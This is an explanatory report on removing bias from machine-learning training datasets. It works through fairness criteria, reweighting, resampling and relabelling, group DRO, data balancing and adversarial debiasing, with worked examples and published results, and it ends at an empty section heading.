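# Removing bias from training datasets, and the limits when no one has said which bias to remove

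## What makes a dataset biased, and what a correction method must be told

Debiasing a dataset means changing the examples a machine-learning model learns from, or how it learns from them, so that the model does not reproduce a pattern that people judge unfair or misleading. Researchers have published methods for this since the late 2000s, mostly for models that help decide who gets a job, a loan or release from jail before trial. The methods work in different ways, but all of them require someone to describe the bias first, which is harder than it looks.

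A training dataset for such a model is usually a table. Each row, or record, describes one case, such as a past loan applicant. Most columns are features, the facts a lender would know when deciding, such as income, employment and credit history. One column is the label, the outcome the model should predict, such as whether the applicant repaid. A group is a set of records that share some characteristic, such as all the women. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation, finds a rule that predicts labels from features with as little error as possible, averaged over all the records, and has no other objective. The model then applies that rule to new people whose labels nobody yet knows.

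Standard training picks up any pattern that lowers the average error. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives two examples. The link between smoking and cancer is knowledge worth extracting, but the association of girls with pink and boys with blue is a stereotype that many people would rather a model did not learn. A learning algorithm has no general way to tell them apart, because both correlations are equally real and the difference lies in social norms and moral judgement.

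### Four things called bias

The phrase "biased data" covers at least four different faults.

Some datasets are unrepresentative samples. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images used to train image-recognition models, came from the United States, against 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag (2019) report in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India. Earlier decisions can also leave gaps in the data. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) give the example in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* of models that predict rearrest before trial, which can learn only from defendants whom a judge released, because those who stayed in jail had no chance to be rearrested.

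In other datasets the labels record past discrimination. For example, a firm may train a model to predict who will be a good employee, using managers' performance reviews as the label. The model then learns to predict the managers' prejudices along with job performance. Adding records does not dilute these prejudices, because the same managers write the new reviews.

A measurement can also mean different things for different groups. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models that select American patients for extra medical care. Many of these models use a patient's predicted future costs as a measure of need. But people with poor access to care have lower costs than equally ill people with good access. In one such model, analysed by Obermeyer and colleagues, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, a lower share than racial disparities in health would suggest.

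Jacobs and Wallach give a simpler example, using height. A measured height is ĥ = h + ε, where h is the true height and ε is the error. If ε averages zero, the mean of many measurements converges on h. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. The average error therefore differs by sex, and even a million profiles would give a very precise but wrong estimate of the height difference between men and women.

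The fourth fault is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. An early medical system learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk from pneumonia. The pattern was real, probably because asthmatic patients received in-patient care more often. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their risk low.

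A remedy for one kind of bias may not fix another. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiling women. She solves the problem by collecting more pictures of women, because her model had lacked data. A colleague whose model rates too few female job candidates as suitable tries the same solution, but it has no effect because his model learned from skewed human ratings. In their notation, a dataset results from a sampling function s, which picks people out of a population, and two measurement functions, r and t, which turn people's true features and true labels into recorded ones. Collecting more data changes s but not r or t.

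### One gap, two histories

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women applied to a firm, which hired 50 of the men and 30 of the women. One possibility is that 50 applicants of each sex could do the job, and the managers turned away 20 capable women. The label "not hired" is then wrong for those 20 if it is read as a record of ability, and changing it corrects a mistake. Another possibility is that the managers hired every capable applicant and nobody else, but only 30 of the women were capable because the colleges that teach the trade had unfairly turned women away. In that case the labels are accurate, and changing them would make the dataset less accurate.

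If the table contains only each applicant's sex and the hiring outcome, both histories produce the same 200 rows. Real tables have more columns, but the difficulty remains. In a similar example, the textbook's *Introduction* lists discriminating managers, an unwelcoming workplace, unequal schooling and intrinsic differences as possible causes of a gap in job ratings, and concludes that the data are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

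Mitchell and colleagues divide the popular notion of bias in two. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the dataset and the world as it currently is. Societal bias is an objectionable feature of the world that an accurate dataset records faithfully. Measuring crime perfectly would remove statistical bias from crime data but leave societal bias, since crime rates also reflect social conditions and how legislators define crimes. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched that figure, but Google changed its results to show more women. Suresh and Guttag treat whether to make such a change as a judgement for the people affected, among others, to make, and one that may go against even perfect data.

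### The four parts of a specified bias

A correction method cannot work on the bare statement that a hiring model is "biased against women". It needs a specified bias, meaning a bias stated precisely enough to measure, and that takes four choices:

- a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that the decision should not depend on in some stated way;
- the groups into which the attribute divides people;
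- the statistical relation that should hold between those groups;
- the data or labels that count as trustworthy when someone checks whether it holds.

This fourfold division is not standard. This report uses it to organise the methods, and it combines distinctions that the literature mostly draws one at a time. In the complaint about the hiring model, for example, the attribute might be sex, and the groups might be the men and women who applied in the last five years. The complaint might be that the model should overlook capable applicants at the same rate in both groups, with capability judged by sales closed rather than managers' ratings. Each part can be challenged. Sales figures, for instance, may reflect customers' prejudices.

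The law sometimes makes the first choice, as when statutes in the United States list race, sex, religion and disability among the protected categories. The second choice still has consequences. Mitchell and colleagues recall the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by Black women. The plaintiffs could not establish sex discrimination, because white women were not treated the same way, or race discrimination, because Black men were not. Similarly, a dataset can be balanced by sex and by race while Black women fare badly in it.

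Spurious features fit the same scheme. For the pneumonia model, the attribute is asthma, the groups are patients with and without it, and the required relation is that asthma should not lower the predicted risk. The trustworthy data would come from patients whose treatment did not depend on their asthma.

People most often leave the fourth choice unstated. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge, such as an applicant's ability, from the observations that stand in for them, such as an admissions test score. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so calling a decision fair requires an assumption about how the two relate. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the scores reflect ability closely. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same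 distribution of ability, in which case a gap in scores must come from the measurement. Friedler and colleagues also allow the second assumption to mean that the groups may really differ, but for reasons outside anyone's control, and that the decision should treat them as equal regardless. That reading covers the college-trained applicants in the second history above. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that whether a dataset contains historical bias depends on which assumption one adopts.

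### Four relations between groups

Most methods take the required relation from a short list of fairness criteria. In the formulas below, A is a person's group, Y is the true label and Ŷ is the model's prediction. Labels and predictions are 1 for positive and 0 for negative. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of positive predictions among members of group a. Each equation must hold for every pair of groups a and b.

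Demographic parity means that the model gives positive predictions to every group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

If a hiring model recommends 30% of the men who apply, it recommends 30% of the women, whatever their qualifications.

Equalised odds means that error rates match. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom the model marks positive, and the false negative rate is the share of truly positive people whom it marks negative. Both must be the same in every group:

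P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

If a lending model turns down one in ten men who would have repaid, it also turns down one in ten women who would have repaid, and it approves equal shares of the men and women who would have defaulted.

Predictive parity means that a positive prediction is right equally often in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

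If 60% of the white defendants a model marks as high risk are later rearrested, then 60% of the Black defendants it marks as high risk are too.

Calibration within groups applies to models that output a score S between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Among people with score s, a fraction s must be truly positive, in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

Of every hundred people with a score of 0.7, about seventy turn out positive, whether the hundred are men or women.

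These criteria generally conflict when groups differ in their base rates, the share of members whose true label is positive. Demographic parity does not use the label Y, and Mitchell and colleagues give distrust of the label as one reason to choose this criterion. The other three depend on Y, so any flaws in the label affect them too.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers a group whose members are more likely than others to be arrested for the same crime. Suppose that 50 people reoffend in each of two groups of 100, but the police arrest 40 of them in the first group and 20 in the second. A model that predicts arrests perfectly satisfies equalised odds, because it makes no errors against the arrest label. Measured against actual offending, however, it misses 10 of the 50 offenders in the first group and 30 of the 50 in the second, so its false negative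 rates are 20% and 60%. In practice, no one can calculate these error rates, because the true offending rates are unknown. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) finds, by analysis and in numerical experiments, that fairness criteria differ considerably in how well they withstand faulty data, and that imposing one without regard to the fault can make the unfairness worse.

### Why deleting the column fails

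Removing the protected attribute from the table may not remove the bias, because other features can be proxies, which carry information about the attribute without naming it. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, give the example of an insurer that never asks about race but sets prices by address and smoking, both of which may correlate strongly with race.

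No single proxy has to be strong. The textbook's chapter *Classification* observes that visiting the website Pinterest was slightly correlated with being female in the United States, far too slightly to identify anyone's gender, whereas a whole browsing history contains many such hints. The hints add up quickly. Take two groups of equal size and a set of independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean that differs between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best possible guess at a person's group is right 54% of the time with one feature, 84% with a hundred and 98% with four hundred. If a model was using the deleted column, training without it can then arrive at practically the same model by way of the other columns. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), the paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro that introduced equalised odds, dismisses "fairness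 through unawareness" as ineffective on these grounds. (Kamiran and Calders tested deletion on census and credit data, alongside the reweighting methods they proposed.)

Deleting the proxies as well is usually undesirable, because many of them are relevant to the decision. For example, how long someone has been programming is relevant to their fitness for a programming job, but it also correlates with gender, because men and women tend to start programming at different ages.

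### Correction before, during and after training

Methods that do use the attribute can be applied at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting, duplicating or dropping records, or by altering labels. It suits someone who controls the data but not the model, and the resulting data can be used to train any kind of model. In-processing changes the training procedure, for example by adding a penalty for unequal error rates to the quantity that training minimises. According to *Classification*, this can give the most useful predictions for a given degree of fairness, because training optimises for both together, but it requires access to the raw data and the training code, and a method often works with only one type of model.

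Post-processing adjusts a finished model's outputs without changing the model. For example, a bank might approve loans for applicants who score above 0.62 in one group and above 0.55 in another. This works even when nobody can examine the model's inner workings. The common objection is that it openly holds members of different groups to different thresholds.

Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications on correcting models that classify tabular data. Of these, 123 used pre-processing, 212 used in-processing and 56 used post-processing, and some used more than one.

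## Reweighting, resampling and relabelling records

Someone can correct a table without altering its features by changing how much each record counts in training, how many copies of it the table contains, or what its label is. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) gives a procedure for each. Researchers still use these procedures. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026), for example, tests versions of the reweighting and resampling methods.

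### Weights that close a gap

Kamiran and Calders work with one protected attribute that has two values, such as sex, and a label that has two values, one of them desirable. They measure discrimination as the difference between the two groups' rates of positive labels:

disc = P(Y = 1 | A = favoured group) − P(Y = 1 | A = deprived group)

For a trained model, Ŷ replaces Y, and a value of zero means demographic parity. The user therefore chooses the attribute and the groups but not the relation, which is built into the method.

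They add two conditions. The model may use the attribute during training but not when it makes predictions, because a firm that scores men and women differently may have to defend that in court. The overall share of positive predictions should stay about the same, because a bank has limited money to lend.

Their running example is a table of ten job applicants. The "weight" column below shows each applicant's weight after reweighing for sex, and the last two columns show how their relabelling method treats each applicant.

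| Sex | Ethnicity | Job type | Outcome | Weight | Score | Outcome after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Native | Board | Hired | 0.75 | 98% | Hired |
| Man | Native | Board | Hired | 0.75 | 89% | Hired |
| Man | Native | Board | Hired | 0.75 | 98% | Hired |
| Man | Non-native | Healthcare | Hired | 0.75 | 69% | Rejected (changed) |
| Man | Non-native | Healthcare | Rejected | 2 | 30% | Rejected |
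| Woman | Non-native | Education | Rejected | 0.67 | 2% | Rejected |
| Woman | Native | Education | Rejected | 0.67 | 40% | Hired (changed) |
| Woman | Native | Healthcare | Hired | 1.5 | 76% | Hired |
| Woman | Non-native | Education | Rejected | 0.67 | 2% | Rejected |
| Woman | Native | Board | Hired | 1.5 | 93% | Hired |

Four of the five men got a job and two of the five women did, so the gap is 40 percentage points. Reweighing gives each record a weight that depends only on its group s and its label c:

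W(s, c) = P(A = s) × P(Y = c) / P(A = s, Y = c)

The numerator is the share of records that would combine s and c if sex and hiring were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually do. Half the applicants are women and six of the ten were hired, so the expected share of hired women is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Their actual share is 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for a rejected woman, 0.75 for a hired man and 2 for the one rejected man. After weighting, the two hired women count as three people and the three rejected women as two. The four hired men also count as three, and the rejected man as two. Both sexes now have a weighted hiring rate of 60%, with no labels changed.

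The learning algorithm multiplies the penalty for each error by the record's weight, so it penalises a mistake about the rejected man three times as heavily as a mistake about a rejected woman.

Closing the gap in the data does not guarantee that the model's predictions will have no gap. In the example, every applicant for a board position was hired, and all three applicants for jobs in education, who were women, were rejected. A model that sees only the job type will recommend the first group and reject the second, whatever the weights. In healthcare, the hired applicants outnumber the rejected one by 2 to 1 before weighting and outweigh him by 2.25 to 2 afterwards, so the model recommends everyone in that group either way. It therefore recommends all five men and two of the five women, a gap of 60 points, with or without the weights. Kamiran and Calders expected only that cleaner data would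 make predictions fairer, and they ran experiments to see how far it did.

### Copying, dropping and relabelling

For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders change the number of records instead. Their example is a dataset of 40 people in which the deprived group has 8 positive and 12 negative labels and the favoured group has 12 positive and 8 negative. If group and label were independent, each of the four combinations would have 10 records, so the method drops two records from each combination that has 12 and duplicates two in each that has 8.

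Uniform sampling drops and duplicates records at random. Preferential sampling trains a ranker, a model that scores how likely each record is to be positive, then drops or duplicates the records closest to the border between positive and negative. The rationale is that discrimination is most likely to have changed the outcome in borderline cases. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found resampling in 20.7% of the GitHub projects it sampled, more than any other pre-processing approach.

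Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, uses the same kind of ranker. It turns the highest-scoring rejected women into hired ones and an equal number of the lowest-scoring hired men into rejected ones. The number of pairs is

M = disc × (number of women) × (number of men) / (number of records)

For the ten applicants this gives 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. The rejected woman with a score of 40% is relabelled as hired and the hired man with a score of 69% as rejected, so each sex now has three hires out of five.

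Relabelling makes most sense when the old decisions were wrong. However, the ranker that selects which decisions to relabel was trained on those same decisions, so any other prejudice in them also affects which ones it selects.

### What happens to ethnicity in the same table

Every method above closes the gap between men and women. But the table also has a column for ethnicity, which Kamiran and Calders do not follow up. The figures in this part are this report's own calculations from their ten rows.

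In the original table, five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives got a job, a gap of 58 points. After reweighing for sex, the natives' weighted hiring rate is 5.25 / 5.92 = 89% and the non-natives' is 0.75 / 4.08 = 18%, so the gap grows to 70 points. This happens because reweighing increases the weight of two hired women, both native, and doubles the weight of a rejected man who is non-native.

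Relabelling for sex does more damage. It promotes a native woman and demotes the only non-native who had got a job. All six natives are now positive examples and all four non-natives are negative ones, a gap of 100 percentage points. A model trained on this table could satisfy demographic parity for sex perfectly by hiring only natives.

Reweighing for both attributes at once also fails. It would treat native men, non-native men, native women and non-native women as four groups. Hired non-native women should make up 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the table, but there are no such records to weight, so the hiring rate of non-native women stays at zero whatever the other weights are.

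Reweighting cannot achieve even the more modest aim of giving men and women the same hiring rate and, separately, natives and non-natives the same rate. For the non-natives to reach the overall rate, the one hired non-native man needs enough weight to offset the rejected man and two rejected women. That weight more than offsets the rejected man alone, so with the three hired native men also counted, the men's rate is too high.

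A table of thousands of records, unlike one of ten, will seldom have an empty combination of values for just two attributes. But each additional attribute multiplies the number of groups while the number of records stays the same. Kamiran and Calders list handling several attributes at once among the problems they had not solved, and describe a case in which black women are deprived and white women favoured, although women as a whole do worse than men. The side effect on an attribute that nobody named also occurs outside toy tables. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier empirical study in which correcting for one attribute could amplify the bias on others.

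### Results on census data, and the price in accuracy

Kamiran and Calders ran their main test on Census Income, a dataset of 48,842 people labelled by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The share of men with the positive label is 19.45 percentage points higher than the share of women. A decision tree trained on the unaltered data produced a gap of 16.48 points in its positive predictions, and deleting the sex column left that gap at 16.65. Deletion worked better on the 2001 Dutch census, where the label is having a prestigious occupation. It reduced the gap from 34.91 to 17.92 points, which is still large. The method gives a user no way to predict which of the two results to expect.

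Preferential sampling did much better on Census Income. It cut the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11 for a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies people by the labels of the seven most similar people in the training data. For the decision tree, it cut the gap from 16.48 to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Putting everyone in the low-income class would be right about 76% of the time. Relabelling balanced accuracy and discrimination similarly well. Reweighing and uniform sampling did somewhat worse, though nearly every combination beat deleting columns. The corrections carried over more fully to learning algorithms that react strongly to small changes in their data, such as decision trees.

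These accuracy figures compare predictions with the original test labels, which contain the gap that the methods try to remove. A model that corrected for past discrimination would therefore be scored as less accurate. Kamiran and Calders knew this but kept the original labels, because measuring accuracy any other way would have required them to assume which labels were wrong.

By this yardstick some loss is unavoidable, and they proved how much. Start with a perfect model, one that reproduces every label. To narrow the gap without changing the number of positive predictions, someone has to turn one favoured person's prediction from positive to negative and one deprived person's from negative to positive. Write n for the number of records, and b and w for the sizes of the deprived and favoured groups. Each such swap adds two errors among n records and narrows the gap by 1/b + 1/w. Dividing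 one by the other gives a straight line:

loss of accuracy = 2 × (b/n) × (w/n) × reduction in disc

The firm in the earlier example hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Closing this 20-point gap lowers accuracy, measured against the firm's own decisions, by 2 × ½ × ½ × 20 = 10 points, because the model rejects ten men the firm hired and accepts ten women it rejected, which makes 20 errors in 200. If the managers had rejected 20 capable women and the model picks its ten extra women from among them, those ten choices are corrections counted as errors, while the ten rejections of men are real mistakes. If the firm can hire more people, the model can accept all 20 women without rejecting any of the men the firm hired. Measured accuracy still falls by 10 points, although none of these changes is a mistake.

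Kamiran and Calders extended the result to imperfect models. If a model has accuracy a, flipping its predictions at random within each group still gives a linear trade-off, but the accuracy loss is multiplied by 2a − 1 because some flips correct errors. Most models also output a score, and flipping the least certain predictions first loses less accuracy. By the random-flip formula, the decision tree's improvement of 13.16 points should have lowered accuracy by about 4.2 points, but accuracy fell by only 1.75 points.

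### Who bears the cost

An average loss of accuracy does not show whose predictions got worse. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 3,000 simulated datasets whose labels were correct by construction. In the most troubling case, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had a condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighing narrowed the gap in false negative rates between the groups, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Its false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. The pattern was the same for six types of model, and overall accuracy hardly changed, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed cases.

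The weights cause this directly by making the condition look equally common in both groups, which lowers the predicted risk of the group where it is more common. Whether that is harmful depends on the labels, and Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to illustrate both possibilities. If women in a minority have it more often and their doctors record it accurately, reweighing hides real cases. If doctors screen these women less often, the records understate their cases, and reweighing may correct part of the error. As with the two histories of the hiring gap, someone has to know how the labels were produced to tell which situation applies.

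A user may not realise that reweighing aims at demographic parity. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of AIF360, a well-known fairness software toolkit, and found no statement of which definition of fairness reweighing pursues, whether it guarantees anything, or what kinds of protected attribute it can handle. They also endorse the view that no general leaderboard of such methods can exist, because each method builds in a definition of bias that suits only some settings.

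Chen and colleagues tested eight methods, including reweighting, on 44 prediction tasks built from five tabular datasets and four types of model. Unprivileged groups gained at the privileged groups' expense. The methods raised the unprivileged groups' rate of favourable predictions by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and lowered the privileged groups' rate by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. This differs from the "levelling down" found in studies of image and text models, where fairness improves because the better-off group does worse and nobody gains.

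Some of this follows from arithmetic, because when a method holds the total number of favourable predictions fixed, one group can receive more only if another receives fewer. Chen and colleagues then applied the best recent method to the unprivileged groups alone. Those groups kept their gains, the privileged groups lost nothing, and the overall rate of favourable predictions was on average only 0.01 higher than when the same method was applied to everyone. But this requires the decision-maker to treat people differently by group when making predictions, which Kamiran and Calders had ruled out.

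Reweighing is also hard to misuse badly. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) compared it with other methods, including learning fair representations, which re-encodes the data. On two of three datasets, learning fair representations often removed every positive label, and on the third it made every label positive. Both results score perfectly on demographic parity because every group has the same rate of positive labels. Reweighing improved the fairness measures on all three datasets and left features and labels intact. In *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which used artificial records with noise added to protect privacy, reweighing reduced accuracy less than the other pre-processing methods did, but learning fair representations again came closest to equal rates.

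### Why weights fade in neural networks

Weights influence which records a decision tree of modest size gets wrong, because it cannot get them all right. A large neural network can often fit every record in its training data. Its training minimises a weighted sum of errors, w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + …, where ℓᵢ is the error on record i and wᵢ is its weight. If training can bring every ℓᵢ close to zero, the sum is close to zero for any set of weights, and the network no longer has to fit some records worse to fit others better.

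Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 photographs each of cats and dogs, weighting one class above the other by ratios of up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the share of new images that a network classified as dogs followed the weights. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a given test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same class weights and differed only in their random starting point. Changing the weights therefore made no more difference than changing the starting point. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

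This has a geometric explanation, which theorists had already proved for linear models. When a line can separate two classes perfectly, long training moves the boundary towards the position that leaves the widest margin to the nearest points on either side. That position depends on where the points lie, and giving a point more weight does not change the position. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the effect for deep networks. Removing records can move the boundary, because some of the points nearest to it may be among those removed. Byrd and Lipton found that dropping part of one class changed a network's predictions, and that weights failed to undo the change.

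Weights regain some of their effect if training includes an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values and so stops the network from fitting the data ever more confidently. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and is often used for the same purpose, did not help. How strongly the weights correct for bias therefore depends on a technical setting that has nothing to do with bias, and Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to choose it.

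### Training for the worst group

Much of the work on neural networks concerns spurious features, and its standard test is an image dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The label is the type of bird and the spurious feature is the background. Together they define four groups, the smallest of which, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A network can do well on nearly all the images by relying on the background. One network given standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

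Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average error with the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over models θ, the maximum over groups g of (average error of θ on group g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each step it raises the weights of groups with high error, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and then adjusts the model in proportion to them. Unlike reweighing, which fixes its weights before training begins, it changes them according to the model's current errors. Sagawa and colleagues use a small counterexample to show that this difference can matter, because for models as complicated as neural networks there may be no fixed set of weights that leads to the best result for the worst-performing group.

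Their first attempt mostly failed, for the reason Byrd and Lipton had identified. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, group DRO and standard training both scored 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Both networks had fitted practically every training image, so even the worst group's training error was near zero and group DRO had nothing left to improve. The networks had memorised the rare images without learning anything that carried over to new ones.

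The remedy was to stop the networks from fitting the data perfectly, either with a much stronger L2 penalty or by ending training early. On CelebA with the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with standard training and 86.7% with group DRO. When a network has to make some errors, minimising the average loss concentrates them in the rare group, and group DRO prevents that. Sagawa and colleagues improved group DRO further by adding a term C/√n to each group's error, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, because memorisation reduces accuracy most in small groups. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

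They also compared group DRO with upweighting, which draws training examples from every group equally often. The table shows worst-group accuracy after they tuned each method. The third dataset, MultiNLI, consists of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a word such as "never", which often appears in pairs that contradict.

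| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Standard training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Replacing standard training with group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. The method requires a group label for every training record, so someone must identify the background, the gender or the negation word as the problem before training starts.

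### Dropping records until the groups are equal

If the groups are known, a cruder option is to discard records until every group is as small as the smallest. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using the same three datasets and a fourth of online comments. For Waterbirds, it leaves four groups of 56 images, or 224 out of 4,795. Average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets was 73.5% for standard training, 78.4% for sampling the groups equally often, 78.8% for discarding records and 80.5% for group DRO. Discarding records was also about seven times as fast as group DRO, and it was the only method whose performance hardly dropped when they removed early stopping and strong penalties, as one would expect from the geometric argument.

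Group DRO leads only because of MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% against 68.9% for dropping records. Across the other three datasets, dropping records scores slightly higher, at 82.2% against 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words affect only a small part of MultiNLI, so balancing discards most of the data to fix a minor problem. They also question whether the benchmarks are too easy, since a few hundred images are enough for networks pretrained on ImageNet to do well on one of them. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for related problems, likewise reports in its literature review that dropping records from the majority can work in very large models where upweighting the minority fails.

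Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter most for choosing a method's settings, such as when to stop training. Researchers choose these settings by checking performance on a separate validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose them by average accuracy, as someone without group labels would have to, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for dropping records, 14.9 for group DRO and 17.2 for equal sampling. These drops are larger than any of the methods' gains over standard training. Some newer methods therefore use group labels only for validation. One of these, in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), gives each record its own weight and matches or beats several methods that have group labels for all the training data.

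Another approach, last-layer retraining, updates only the final layer of a network that has already had standard training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes the method as reducing every group to the size of the smallest and retraining that layer on the remaining data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected models better than last-layer retraining but took longer, and that two newer methods usually improved them more than either. In one of its tests on artificial images, a network had misclassified nearly all of the minority examples. Group DRO corrected about half of these errors, but the network lost some accuracy on the majority.

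### Adding synthetic records

Another approach is to try to create more rare records instead of dropping common ones. Blow, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Data Augmentation via Diffusion Model to Enhance AI Fairness*, trained a generator on Census Income and added up to 150,000 artificial records to about 28,000 real ones. This did little to improve fairness by race. With all the artificial records added, the gap in positive predictions fell from 24.4 points to 21.8 for logistic regression, a simple linear model, but grew from 29.5 to 41.5 for naive Bayes, another simple model. The generator had learned to reproduce the proportions of the original table, including this gap.

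Reweighing the real records without adding artificial ones cut the logistic regression's gap to 5.2 points. Reweighing and adding 150,000 artificial records cut it to 1.3 points, but with 100,000 artificial records the gap was 10.4 points, so the extra data did not help reliably. For a nearest-neighbour model on the real data, the results before and after reweighing were identical to four decimal places, probably because the software ignored the weights. Kamiran and Calders designed resampling for this situation.

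Synthetic data can help more when they supply rare combinations of class and spurious feature. *SAGE* (2026) generates images of combinations that the training data lack, such as waterbirds on land, and retrains a network's last layer on them. Worst-group accuracy rose on Waterbirds and CelebA, with little loss in average accuracy.

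## Adversarial debiasing and the removal of group information

Unlike reweighting and relabelling, which alter the data, adversarial debiasing alters the training procedure. It adds a second model, the adversary, which tries to predict each person's protected attribute from the first model's output. Training rewards the first model for predicting labels accurately and penalises it when the adversary predicts the attribute well. In a more ambitious version, the adversary predicts the attribute from a network's internal features, so that no later model built on those features can depend on the attribute either.

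### Two models with opposed objectives

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes a version of adversarial debiasing that works with any model trained by gradient descent. In gradient descent, each training step computes a gradient, which is how fast a loss (a measure of error) rises as each of the model's parameters increases. The step then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

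Zhang and colleagues call the first model the predictor and compute two gradients for its parameters. One, g_P, is the gradient of the predictor's own loss, its error on the labels. The other, g_A, is the gradient of the adversary's loss, its error in guessing the protected attribute. The predictor moves against this combination:

g_P − (projection of g_P onto g_A) − α g_A

The adversary meanwhile takes ordinary training steps to improve its guesses.

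The first term, g_P, makes the predictions more accurate. The middle term removes the part of g_P that lies along g_A, because improving the predictions can otherwise make the attribute easier to guess. The last term moves the parameters in the direction that raises the adversary's loss, and the constant α scales this movement.

Suppose the predictor has two parameters, with g_P = (2, 1), g_A = (1, 0) and α = 0.25. Without the middle term, the combination is (1.75, 1) and the predictor moves in the direction (−1.75, −1). Only the first parameter affects the adversary, so this move lowers the adversary's loss despite the last term. The projection of g_P onto g_A is (2, 0). Subtracting that as well makes the predictor move in the direction (0.25, −1), which raises the adversary's loss and still lowers the predictor's.

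### The adversary's inputs select the criterion

The same procedure can enforce different fairness criteria, depending on what information the adversary receives.

If the adversary receives only the prediction, it can predict group membership better than chance only when predictions are distributed differently in the two groups. If it can do no better than chance, the predictor therefore satisfies demographic parity.

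If the adversary also receives the true label, it can use what the label reveals about the group, such as the fact that most high earners are men. The model's prediction then helps the adversary predict the group only if it differs between men and women who have the same label. Removing that difference gives equalised odds. Training the adversary only on people whose true label is positive equalises the false negative rates but does not constrain the false positive rates.

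The user can therefore choose the relation between groups, which Kamiran and Calders's reweighing does not allow. But someone still has to name the attribute and record it for the training data, though some later adversarial methods don't require this.

### Cancelling a proxy

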